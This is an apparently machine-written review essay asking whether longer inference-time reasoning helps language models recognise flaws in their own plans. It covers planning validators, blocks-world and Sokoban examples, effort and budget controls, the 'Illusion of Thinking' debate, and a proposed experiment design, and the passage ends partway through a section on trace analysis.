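# Does longer inference-time reasoning help language models recognise flaws in their own plans?

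## What a flawed plan is and how a flaw is established

Inference-time reasoning is text that a language model generates to work on a problem before answering. It takes computation every time somebody uses the model. Language models produce text in tokens, units about the size of a short word. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write out its work before it answers, usually by reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers). The written work is called the reasoning trace, and it can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Many models have a thinking budget, a limit or setting that controls how many tokens the trace may take up.

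When reasoning, a model will often propose a plan, go back over it, and then keep or change it. A longer trace leaves more room for this, so one might expect a model with more tokens to catch more of its own mistakes. Testing this requires knowing, independently of the model, whether the plan was flawed and where, because a passage that reads like careful checking may check nothing. Nobody can settle this for a marketing strategy or a short story. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) therefore restricts its study of self-critique to formal problems, where a program can decide whether an answer is right and whether a criticism of it is right. Planning puzzles are a natural choice because they can be checked in this way.

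### A plan that fails at step five

A planning task consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, and a plan is a sequence of actions meant to lead from the start to the goal. Researchers usually write the task in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which splits it into two files. The domain file lists the types of object, the relations that can hold between them and the available actions, while the task file names the particular objects, the starting state and the goal (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*).

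Every action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Hoffmann (2011), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, treats a state s as a set of facts and describes each action a by a precondition pre(a), an add list add(a) and a delete list del(a). If pre(a) holds in s, the next state is s with the facts in add(a) added and those in del(a) then removed. If pre(a) does not hold, the next state is undefined. Checking whether a step is legal therefore requires no judgement.

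The usual toy domain is the blocks world, which *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) describes to language models in plain English. A single hand moves blocks around a table, holding one at a time. It can pick a block up from the table, put it down, unstack it from another block, or stack it on another block. It can lift only a clear block, meaning one with nothing on top, and can stack only onto a clear block.

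Suppose blocks A and B stand on the table and C stands on A. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. A model proposes to deal with A first:

| Step | Action | What must hold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A, C is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds C; A is clear |
| 2 | Put C down | The hand holds C | C is on the table and clear; the hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up A | A is on the table, A is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds A |
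| 4 | Stack A on B | The hand holds A, B is clear | A is on B; B is no longer clear; the hand is empty |
| 5 | Pick up B | B is on the table, B is clear, the hand is empty | Illegal: A is on B |

The error in step five is easy to miss, partly because two of the step's three conditions hold. A reader who remembers that B is on the table and the hand is free may accept the step without checking the third.

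A plan that works has six steps: unstack C from A, put C down, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. No shorter plan works, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes a lift and a release. The flawed plan breaks the rules at step five, but the mistake was at step three, when the hand picked up A instead of B. Because step three was legal, a model that checks only legality will find the problem two steps after the choice it needs to change.

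### Kinds of flaw

The plan in the table contains an illegal step. Cutting the plan off after step four removes that step but leaves B on the table when it should be on C, so the plan now has an unmet goal. A model could easily produce this shortened version by noticing the problem at step five and deleting the step.

Both failures can be undone, because each of the four actions has another that reverses it. Hoffmann proved that in any solvable blocks task it is always possible to return to an earlier state. After step four, the hand can lift A off B again, put it down, and build the tower in the right order, which gives a correct but inefficient plan of ten steps. The blocks world is therefore poorly suited to studying irreversible mistakes.

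In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto marked squares, but cannot pull them. *PACE* (2026), a paper on long-horizon reasoning, points out that a box in a corner between two walls can never come out again. Unless that corner is a marked square, the level is lost, even though the player can still make legal moves. This is a dead end, which *The FF Planning System* (2011), the description of an influential planning program, defines as a state that the actions can reach and from which no sequence of actions achieves the goal. An unfinished plan also leaves its goal unmet, but adding steps at the end may rescue it, whereas a plan with a dead end needs a change somewhere before the push that trapped the box.

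Some goals are impossible from the start. For example, no arrangement of blocks can have A on B and B on A. The starting state is then already a dead end by the FF definition, so every plan is flawed and the correct answer is that the task is impossible. This is an unusual answer to require of models, because they are almost always given solvable puzzles.

In games, unlike single-player puzzles, a plan can be flawed because it relies on the opponent's cooperation. A chess plan may be legal at every step and lead to a winning position if the opponent cooperates, but still lose to one simple reply. It is sound only if it has an answer to every move the opponent can make.

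### Validators and solvers

These flaws take very different amounts of work to prove. Illegal steps and unmet goals are easy to prove because a plan is finite, so a program called a validator can simulate its execution and check the result. *PDDL2.1* (2011), which defines a later version of the language, calls validation tractable for this reason. It also covers harder cases, in which actions take time.

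The standard validator is VAL, developed for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans. Its developers, Howey, Long and Fox (2004), call a plan valid if it is executable and its final state satisfies the goal. They wanted an independent check even on planners whose designers had proved them sound, since such a proof depends on the designers' own formulation of the rules. The same worry applies to language models, and I think more strongly, because a model that misreads a rule while planning is likely to misread it again while checking.

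VAL takes the domain file, the task file and one or more plans. According to its manual, King's College London's *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, if a precondition fails, the tool also works out how the state would have to change for the precondition to hold. The planning system in *SCOPE* (2026) reduces such output to the index of the failing action, the violated conditions and the goals still unmet. For the blocks plan, these would be step five, "B is clear" and "B on C". Researchers can use these three items to grade a model's criticism of its own plan, and not just its verdict.

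Only the first illegal step counts, though. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* (Kumar and Cohen, 2026) defines it as the smallest i for which action i is not applicable in the state just before it. Kumar and Cohen ignore everything afterwards, because an illegal action leaves the next state undefined and any later "errors" are consequences of it. So it makes little sense to score a model on how many errors it lists. Kumar and Cohen also call a plan "valid" if it breaks no rule and "successful" if it also reaches the goal, whereas in VAL a "valid" plan must do both. A figure for valid plans may therefore include plans that miss the goal, depending on which definition is used.

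Dead ends are hard to establish because every possible continuation has to fail, and a single simulation tests only one. Establishing them requires a solver that searches exhaustively. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a simple one for Sokoban, in which a state consists of the player's cell and the cells that hold boxes. Breadth-first search tries every move from the current state, then every move from each state it reached, and so on. If it runs out of new states without finding a solved one, the current state is a dead end. The number of states is at most the number of ways to place the boxes times the number of cells left for the player. With 20 floor cells and two boxes, that is 190 × 18 = 3,420 states, which a computer can search almost instantly. In *Lost in the Grid*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) run a solver after every push in a model's plan,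 so they can identify the push that made the level unsolvable.

However, the search must finish to prove that a task is unsolvable, and the number of states grows very quickly with the number of boxes. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) ran a breadth-first search with a fixed budget, which failed to solve 74 of their 200 blocks tasks. They were right to leave those tasks unlabelled. A blocks task with a consistent goal can always be solved by putting every block on the table and then building, so counting timeouts as proof of impossibility would have produced many false labels. Where the stakes justify the effort, some planners can produce a certificate of unsolvability that a separate program verifies. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) traces this line of work back to 2017.

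### Fresh tasks and disguised words

A validator can show whether a plan works, but not how the model produced it. If a puzzle and its solution were in the training data, the model may have remembered the solution instead of planning, which leaves no plan to check for flaws. Researchers usually guard against this by generating new tasks. Corrêa and colleagues made 360, 45 for each of eight domains, with up to 477 blocks in the blocks tasks. Zhang and colleagues build Sokoban levels by starting from the solved position and pulling boxes backwards, which guarantees that each level has a solution, so any deadlock in their data results from the model's moves.

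Even new tasks are described in familiar words. A model has learned from a great deal of ordinary text that one cannot easily lift a block with another on top, so it may avoid the mistake without using the rules it was given. Researchers therefore replace these words. In the Mystery Blocksworld of Valmeekam and colleagues, picking up a block becomes "attack", a clear block has "province", and "on" becomes "craves", but the two versions are identical to a classical planning program. The flawed plan above now fails because it attacks B when B lacks province.

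Language models solved fewer planning tasks when Corrêa and colleagues replaced all names with random strings. GPT-4.1 went from 20 solved tasks to none, GPT-5 from 205 to 152, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only from 245 to 231. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning traces show that it regularly recognised four of the eight domains, including Sokoban, from their structure. But it lost just seven tasks on the four domains it did not recognise, so recognition cannot be the main reason it held up. It also wrote far longer traces on the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching the limit of 65,536 tokens. Longer reasoning went with slightly lower success here, presumably because harder tasks draw out more text, so simply correlating trace length with results can be misleading.

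Debnath and colleagues tested how failures change when the words in a planning task are renamed. On the same 40 blocks tasks, the share of working plans from Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, fell from 67.5% to 40.0% after the renaming. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the confidence intervals overlap a little. The model never declined to answer. The extra failures were malformed and inapplicable actions, which a step-by-step check against the stated rules would have caught.

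### Fewer errors, detection and repair

If a model solves more puzzles with a larger thinking budget, it may have written a better first plan that had no flaw to notice. It may also have tried more plans and found a good one that way, or noticed a flaw in an existing plan and repaired it. Only the last explanation is relevant to whether longer reasoning helps a model recognise flaws in its own plans, and a success rate does not separate it from the other two.

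A little arithmetic shows how badly. Let p be the share of tasks on which the first plan works, d the chance that the model notices the flaw when there is one, and r the chance that it then finds a working replacement. Leaving aside repeated tries, and assuming that the model never spoils a plan that was fine, the success rate is

p + (1 − p) × d × r.

In an invented example, a model's first plan is sound with probability p = 0.5, the model detects a flaw in an unsound plan with probability d = 0.2, and it repairs a detected flaw with probability r = 0.5. Its overall success rate is 55%. If a larger reasoning budget raises p to 0.7 and changes nothing else, success rises to 73%. Success also rises to 73% if the budget instead raises only d, to 0.92. A benchmark that reports only overall success therefore can't show whether the model got better at detecting its own flaws or just made fewer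 flawed plans.

The assumption that the model never spoils a good plan is also generous. In experiments by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4, which is now several model generations old, rejected its own correct answers often enough that self-critique lowered its overall performance.

Improvement from extra attempts can also be mistaken for a model recognising its own flaws. Stechly and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4 the same prompt, without earlier attempts or criticism, until an outside checker accepted an answer. This kept most of the improvement that more elaborate feedback had produced, even though only the checker was detecting errors. Kumar and Cohen made a similar comparison without an outside checker, using DeepSeek V3 on a small grid-navigation task. A majority vote over five separate answers reached the goal 45% of the time, compared with 44% for five rounds of self-critique. Voting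 doesn't involve detecting flaws, so it's hard to attribute much of the self-critique result to flaw detection.

A model can detect a flaw without repairing it, for example by deleting step five from the blocks plan. It can also repair a flaw that someone else has pointed out. Kumar and Cohen cite work by Tyen and others, who found that models often fail to locate a mistake even when they can correct it once they know where it is. If the model is told "your plan is wrong, try again" during a test, it no longer has to detect the flaw, so the test then measures only repair or a fresh attempt.

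Most benchmarks were not designed to make these distinctions. Corrêa and colleagues allow one attempt per task and count it as solved if the output contains a plan that passes VAL. This is a fair measure of planning ability, but it does not show which of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 245 solved tasks had a correct plan from the start and which had one that the model corrected partway through its trace. Low scores can also hide the causes of failure. Zhang and colleagues found five open models that solved at most 1.3% of Sokoban levels from images in a single response. Separate probes traced one model's failures to misreading the board and the other four models' failures to not applying the rules. A model that misreads the board can check its plan carefully and still approve pushing a box into a corner.

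One PlanBench test gives a model a finished plan and asks whether it works. If it doesn't, the model must name either the first step that cannot be executed and a missing precondition, or a missing goal condition. GPT-4 answered correctly on 352 of 600 blocks tasks, but wrote a working plan of its own on only 206 of 600. Those scores are now out of date. The design is still useful, but the plans come from the benchmark, so it measures whether a model can find a flaw in a plan it did not write.

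## Varying how long a model reasons

To test whether longer reasoning improves flaw detection, a researcher has to change only the length of the reasoning, but the usual methods all change something else too. Some cut the model off mid-reasoning, some use a different model, and one adds a hint that the plan may be wrong.

### Effort settings, caps and "Wait"

The simplest method is the effort setting. Many developers offer levels such as low, medium and high, so a researcher can run one model on the same problems at each level. However, it is hard to know what the levels do. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), a comparison of eight models on four benchmarks, ends with a request that providers specify what each level controls. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), two models wrote arithmetic traces of almost the same length at low and high effort, and the type of task mattered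 far more than the setting. The proposed explanation is that the setting acts as an upper limit, while training largely determines how much the model writes below it. So if accuracy stays flat between two levels, researchers should first check whether the traces got longer.

A higher effort setting can also change how a model reasons. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) sorted agents' reasoning into eight kinds of action and found that higher effort can shift it from deriving conclusions towards retrieving information, verifying and recovering. More verification could help a model detect flaws, but most rechecks may only confirm what the model had already concluded, as *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

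Token caps give more exact control. The model reasons up to a fixed number of tokens, and then the researcher's program closes the trace and makes it answer. However, a low cap can cut the model off partway through its reasoning, so the score reflects the interruption as well as the shorter reasoning. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) gives an example from a benchmark of questions about images. The model scored 68.9% with thinking off and 61.6% with a cap of 1,024 tokens, presumably because the cap often fell before it had reached an answer. It needed about 4,000 tokens to pass the no-thinking score, reaching 72.3%. In a planning test, a low cap may end the trace before the model starts checking its plan, which would make it seem unable to recognise flaws it had no chance to look for.

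A researcher can test a model without reasoning in two ways, by switching thinking off or by leaving it on and filling in the trace. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) does the latter, with one sentence stating that the thinking is finished. For some models in *S1Arena-MM* (2026), accuracy was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower with an empty trace in thinking mode than with thinking switched off, a difference as large as many of the effects that researchers attribute to reasoning.

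*s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) introduced budget forcing, which can cap or extend a model's reasoning. To extend it, the program suppresses the marker that would end the trace and appends the word "Wait", and the model continues from there. This raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30.

Later work suggests that the gain is fragile. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes the smooth rise in the original curve mainly to cutting reasoning short at the low end, and reports that repeating "Wait" had erratic effects, with the fourth helping and the fifth hurting. *Budget Internalization* (2026) found that a model trained at a fixed budget wrote more after "Wait" but did not regain the usual benefit of a larger budget.

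The word "Wait" poses a further problem for flaw detection, because people write it when they have just spotted a mistake. A model that finds a flaw after reading it has been prompted to look for one, and the same prompt may push it to abandon a plan that was fine. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes two versions of the technique, and both include this hint. One appends "Wait" a set number of times, and the other keeps appending it until the trace reaches an exact length. A neutral continuation, such as "Next", would be a sensible control.

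The last common method compares a reasoning model with a closely related non-reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are such a pair, but R1 has also had extra training, so differences between them may not come from the length of the reasoning trace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a cleaner comparison because users can turn its thinking on or off. But in both cases the two versions write different plans, so the comparison doesn't show whether one would have detected the flaws in the other's plan.

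### Why long traces go with wrong answers

Comparing long traces with short ones, without varying the reasoning budget, can make longer reasoning look harmful even when it helps, because harder problems draw longer traces. This probably happened with the renamed planning tasks. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy puzzles using 1,000 tokens and 20% of hard ones using 10,000. With double the budget, it solves 95% of the easy puzzles using 2,000 tokens and 40% of the hard ones using 20,000. The extra reasoning helped on both kinds of puzzle, but in the pooled data the shortest traces are right 90% of the time and the longest only 40%.

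Pooling results across models can be similarly misleading. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested ten models on computer-use tasks and found that those which spent more reasoning tokens tended to pass fewer tasks, with a correlation of −0.697. But raising reasoning effort from low to high within each model improved the results of five, left four unchanged and worsened only one, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which fell from 13.5% to 3.0%. Its repetitive reasoning used up its allowance of 20 steps, a limit it reached in 91.9% of its failed rounds.

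Comparing several traces on the same problem removes differences in difficulty. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) did this with 50 traces for each of the 30 AIME problems, sorted by length into five bins. Accuracy rose with length and then fell, both on several individual problems and on average. Multiplication showed the same pattern when each number had between about seven and eleven digits. R1 always multiplied smaller numbers correctly and almost always got much larger ones wrong, whatever the trace length. The paper calls the range of lengths that works best for a particular problem its "sweet spot".

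R1's accuracy does peak at an intermediate trace length, but stopping the longer traces there might not have corrected them. R1 determined the length of each trace, and *Thoughtology* offers two explanations for the decline after the peak. In one, the model takes a wrong path early and continues without finding the answer until it stops, so the trace is long because the model is failing. In the other, it finds the right answer, wrongly judges it to be mistaken and ends with a different one. The extra reasoning causes the error only in the second case.

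*ARBOR* (2026) has evidence that fits the first explanation. It compares finished traces with traces that ran out of budget on the same question, and marks each stretch of reasoning from which no correct solution was reachable. On PlanBench tasks, the median unfinished trace had 10,860 tokens in such stretches, while the median finished trace had 4,724. The ratio was also about two on two other kinds of puzzle. Some traces therefore probably grow long because the model fails to notice that it should backtrack, which would make length correlate with error even if the extra tokens were harmless.

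### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known study in this area is *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (June 2025). It used four puzzles whose size could be increased one unit at a time, and simulated every move of every answer. One was the blocks world. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time and never a larger disk onto a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In checker jumping, n red and n blue pieces swap ends of a row in at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In the river crossing, n actors and their n agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is present.

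The experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI's o3-mini was tested only for final accuracy because OpenAI did not reveal its reasoning traces. Each model had 25 attempts at each problem size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt for the Claude and DeepSeek models.

A thinking model writes far more per attempt, so Shojaee and colleagues also compared the pairs at equal numbers of tokens, which gave the non-thinking model more attempts. They used pass@k, which counts a puzzle as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. The non-thinking models did as well or better on small puzzles, the thinking models did better on medium ones, and both fell to zero on large ones. This fairly compares what the models can produce with the same number of tokens, but it is weak evidence about whether they notice errors, because pass@k gives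 credit for a correct attempt even when the model could not have picked it out from the wrong ones.

The traces grew longer as the puzzles got larger, but near the point where accuracy collapsed they began to shrink, even though the models had plenty of token budget left. The drop was sharpest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude. A researcher who used trace length to measure difficulty would therefore rank some of the hardest puzzles as easier than the medium ones.

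The part of Shojaee and colleagues' study most relevant to flaw detection is their analysis of Claude's traces. They extracted every complete solution the model wrote while thinking, ran each through the simulator and recorded its position in the trace. On easy puzzles the model often wrote the correct solution early and then went on to wrong ones, while on medium puzzles it wrote wrong solutions before the correct one. On the hardest puzzles it wrote no correct solution and often stuck with an early wrong one.

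The sequence of solutions on the medium puzzles may reflect detection and repair in some cases, but a model that tried one plan after another, without ever identifying what was wrong with the last, would produce the same sequence. On the easy puzzles, part of the apparent decline could come from how solutions were counted. Shojaee and colleagues removed duplicates, keeping only the first appearance of each solution. If a model finds the answer early and repeats it five times, the repeats are dropped, and anything recorded later must be a different list of moves, which is more likely to be wrong.

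One trace in their appendix shows both kinds of checking error, with Claude rejecting a good opening and later accepting a bad plan. The puzzle has two actors, two agents and a boat for two, and is so small that the prompt's example of the answer format is a working solution. Claude starts by sending both actors across, then objects that neither can return alone without meeting the wrong agent. The objection is wrong because both agents are still on the starting bank, so either actor would find their own agent there. This opening can lead to a solution in five crossings. Claude later settles on a plan whose third crossing leaves the first actor on the far bank with the second agent, while the first agent is on the near bank. It writes out this position, misses the rule violation and declares the plan correct.

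### Output limits, impossible crossings and tools

The replies came within days. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) argued that the collapse came from the test, not the models. Listing a Hanoi solution takes about ten tokens per move, so a solution exceeds the 64,000-token limit at 12 or 13 disks. Some models also wrote that they were stopping to avoid an overlong answer. But Lawsen conceded that most models failed before nine disks, well within the limit.

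Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version that the models made illegal moves early, rather than running out of space for their output. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, which needs 255 moves, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50. They also removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, suggest that small errors add up over many moves. A model that gets each move right with probability 0.9999 has only a 44% chance of completing the 8,191 moves for 13 disks. A first error near move 50 suggests an error rate of about 2% per move, which would give about a 0.6% chance of completing the 255 moves for eight disks. That matches the collapse at eight disks. But the same rate would give only a 53% chance of completing the 31 moves for five disks, where Claude was nearly perfect, so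 a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation. Something about larger puzzles made each move less reliable or made errors harder to catch.

Lawsen's objection to the river crossing was more damaging. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original study had scored models as failing on those sizes. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes, pointing out that their models already collapsed at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings. That defends the result for the models they tested, but doesn't show that the puzzle is a general barrier. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable crossings, and it reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. It struggled most with four and five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings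 work. They also split the Tower of Hanoi into stages to keep each answer short. Gemini still broke down at about eight disks, so output length can't explain that failure.

The other replies gave the models tools. Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they wrote correct ones in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials to draw firm statistical conclusions. Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, found that with a Python interpreter or an external scratchpad, reasoning models beat their non-reasoning counterparts at every level of difficulty, including those where Apple had found no advantage.

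Khan and colleagues report that, without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes called solvable river-crossing puzzles "logically impossible". With Python, on a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four, it began with a flawed method, simulated it, and replaced it with one that worked after the first failed in the simulation. GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, had the same tool but used it to carry out a flawed plan without detecting the flaw. This is a single case study, and the flaw was revealed by a simulation that o4-mini chose to run and then acted on. Testing plans this way is valuable in practice, but it is a different ability from finding an illegal step by reading through a plan.

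### When more reasoning makes answers worse

A month after the Apple study, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. They tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team on three groups of tasks. In the first, models had to answer a trivial question despite distractions, such as counting the fruits when given an apple and an orange along with irrelevant probabilities or computer code. In the second, they had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives, only some of which were informative. The third consisted of zebra puzzles, which involve using clues to work out who has which property and in which position.

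The study varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled version, the prompt included an instruction to think more or less and a token budget. In the natural version, the model answered each question five times with no set length, and the five answers were ranked from shortest to longest.

With controlled budgets, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the counting questions fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% with distracting mathematics, and to about 80% with distracting code. In the natural version, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when there were five distractors. But OpenAI's o3 improved with controlled budgets on the code version, and no model declined on standard arithmetic benchmarks. When Claude Opus 4 predicted grades without examples, it gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress as it reasoned longer. A few worked examples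 in the prompt largely corrected this.

Zebra puzzles come closest to planning because the model has to track many constraints. The controlled results were mixed: Claude Opus 4 improved, declined and then recovered as its traces grew. The natural results were worse and more consistent. Gema and colleagues suggest that an explicit budget may restrain aimless exploration. Another explanation is that models write more when they struggle, which is also a weakness of the DeepSeek-R1 sweet spot finding. The controlled declines are therefore stronger evidence that extra reasoning can itself do harm. In the longest zebra traces, models also often second-guessed their deductions, so a model can doubt its deductions more without getting better at judging them.

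*The Deterministic Horizon*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports more broadly that accuracy falls as explanations lengthen on tasks that need an exact chain of steps. It puts the threshold at roughly 19 to 31 steps and argues for handing such work to tools. A fixed threshold is hard to reconcile with Gemini 2.5 Pro's river crossings, which took up to 200 moves. How much the model must keep track of at each step probably matters more than the number of steps.

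*Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compares a single long trace with other ways of using the same number of tokens, testing three small open models on the AIME. The table shows how many of 30 problems the strongest model, Qwen3-8B, solved with 24,000 thinking tokens in total.

| Use of the tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One long trace | 20 | 18 |
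| Three answers, majority vote | 19 | 18 |
| Answer, self-critique, revised answer | 18 | 20 |
| Three answers, merged by a fourth call | 24 | 22 |

Merging did best, and the self-critique row shows no clear gain over one long trace. With only 30 problems, chance alone moves a score by two or three, and the single trace had solved 22 of the 2024 problems with a smaller budget of 20,000 tokens. Iacobacci and colleagues also enforced their budgets as minimums by inserting "Wait", so the long single trace contains the most artificial prompting. In a side experiment, they had the model judge, without thinking, whether its answer was correct before letting it revise. It mostly accepted its first answer, so it made few revisions.

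### Effort experiments in 2026

By 2026, researchers commonly tested a single model at several effort levels. *CaveBench* (2026), a benchmark about inferring physical causes from images, tested two frontier models on the same 200 six-step questions. OpenAI's Sol rose from 59.5% at low effort to 74.0% at high effort, while Google's Gemini fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. The effect also varied by topic within a model. Sol's score rose from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums but fell from 70% to 50% on stress patterns in transparent materials. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* likewise found that higher effort often raises a model's total score even though the model fails some tasks it solved at lower effort.

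Longer reasoning can raise a score for reasons other than better judgement. In *Sanzaru* (2026), for example, a team of models plays a game in which it has to take the right actions on a bomb. Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of 216 games with thinking off, 30.6% with a 4,096-token cap and 59.7% with no cap. The first increase came mostly from teams running out of time less often. The number of games that ended in a wrong action rose from 97 to 109, and as a share of games that didn't time out, it fell only from 69% to 62%. With no cap, that share was at most 40%, so the longer reasoning did improve the actions, though not necessarily by catching mistakes.

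*Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) scored summaries of the model's reasoning for signs of checking, though the task was writing references rather than plans. The score for verifying bibliographic details rose from about 1.5 at low effort to 2.9 at high effort, and the references improved too. But within high effort, the score was almost the same for the worst reference lists (2.87) as for the best (2.96), so visible checking was a poor guide to whether a particular answer was sound.

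As of December 2026, there seems to be no published experiment that varies one frontier model's reasoning effort and measures how often it detects flaws in its own plans. Existing studies score final answers or count passages that look like checking. There is a lot of data on whether a bigger reasoning budget improves results, but whether it improves flaw detection in current models is an open question.

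### A design that separates planning from checking

The missing experiment would test one model on the same set of problems at several reasoning budgets. If the model plans from scratch at each budget, counting how many of its flawed first plans it catches gives a biased measure of detection. If a larger budget produces better first plans, the remaining flawed plans probably have subtler flaws. Detection could then appear to get worse even if the model had become better at checking.

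To vary only the reasoning budget for the review, an experiment can reuse one saved set of plans. The model writes a plan for every task at a single moderate budget, and a validator sorts the plans into sound and flawed. The same model then reviews these plans at each budget. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical image questions, kept the candidate answers fixed in this way. The odds that a model misjudged an answer were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong. Most errors were therefore false acceptances, which a single accuracy figure would not have shown.

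| Score | Measured on | What the researcher counts |
|---|---|---|
| First-plan accuracy | Fresh attempts at each budget | First complete plans that pass the validator |
| Detection | Saved flawed plans | Reviews that name the first illegal step and the missing condition, or the unmet goal |
| False alarms | Saved sound plans | Reviews that reject the plan |
| Repair | Saved flawed plans, with the validator's report | Replacement plans that pass the validator |

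The false alarms are essential. Let f be the chance that the model rejects a sound plan and k the chance that its replacement is also sound. With p, d and r as before (a sound first plan, detection and repair), the success rate becomes

p × (1 − f × (1 − k)) + (1 − p) × d × r.

Suppose p, r and k are all 0.5. If the model detects 40% of flaws and rejects 5% of sound plans at a low budget, its success rate is about 59%. If it detects 80% of flaws but rejects 40% of sound plans at a high budget, its success rate is 60%. Detection doubles, but final accuracy barely changes. The doubling also overstates how much better the model has become at recognising flaws, because it now rejects far more plans of both kinds. The gap between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate grows only from 35 to 40 points.

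Researchers should test repair in a separate run, giving the model the validator's report with every flawed plan. Otherwise they would measure repair only on flaws the model had found, which are probably the easier ones. For detection, the prompt should require a verdict before any new plan. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) has useful wording for this. Its critique prompt requires the model to identify the earliest concrete error or state that it found none, while a separate prompt only requires it to continue and check. Some tasks should have no solution, as *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) recommends, because researchers can't otherwise detect a model's inability to decline.

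With an open model, researchers can test several reasoning budgets using a single review. *ThinkJev* (2026) generates one trace, copies it up to set points such as 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, ends the reasoning in each copy and asks for the answer. Each shorter review is then the exact beginning of the longer ones, so random differences between runs don't affect the comparison. Closed models usually allow only effort settings, so researchers should report the number of tokens used at each level. With either kind of model, they should count reviews that hit the limit before reaching a verdict separately from missed flaws.

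Reviewing a saved plan is still a little artificial, since a model may treat a plan in its prompt differently from one it has just written in its trace. A smaller set of uninterrupted runs would test for this difference. Shojaee and colleagues told their models to write out the complete list of moves whenever they considered a solution, which let a program find and validate each plan in the trace. With the same instruction, researchers could check whether the model drops its flawed plans and whether it gives the right reason.

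The number of tasks matters as much as the design. At a detection rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way with 200 flawed plans and 18 with 30. Puzzles on which the model's first plan fails about half the time supply enough flawed and sound plans. Because the model reviews the same plans at every reasoning budget, the researcher can also list which flaws it caught only at the larger budget and which only at the smaller one.

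## Counting the real checks in a reasoning trace

Researchers can also look through existing traces for places where the model noticed a flaw. They can find the first complete answer in a trace and check whether and how the rest of the reasoning changes it. This is more useful than counting phrases such as "wait" and "let me double-check", which reveals little because a model can write these and then change nothing. Most of this work has used mathematics problems, because their answers are easy to mark.

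### From the first answer to the last

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. They collected 3,427 traces per model on five sets of mathematics problems, from Math500, where the best models get over 95% right, to the much harder AIME. A separate language model, which did not have to solve the problems, read each trace line by line and recorded every line that stated an answer or was one trivial step away from it. Four people checked 426 of the recorded answers and accepted 94% of them. A rule-based program then marked each answer right or wrong, and the researchers used these marks to sort the stretches of reasoning between consecutive answers into five types.

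| Answer before | Answer after | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model confirmed a good answer |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | The model missed its error |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | The model noticed an error without repairing it, or just tried something else |
| Wrong | Right | The model repaired its error, or a fresh attempt happened to work |
| Right | Wrong | The model spoiled a good answer |

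A stretch of reasoning is a confirmatory reflection if it repeats the previous wrong answer or follows one right answer with another. When a model changes one wrong answer to a different wrong answer, it may have detected an error without repairing it, and a count of repairs would miss this.

Comparing only the first answer with the final one gives a simple identity:

final accuracy = first-answer accuracy + share repaired − share spoiled.

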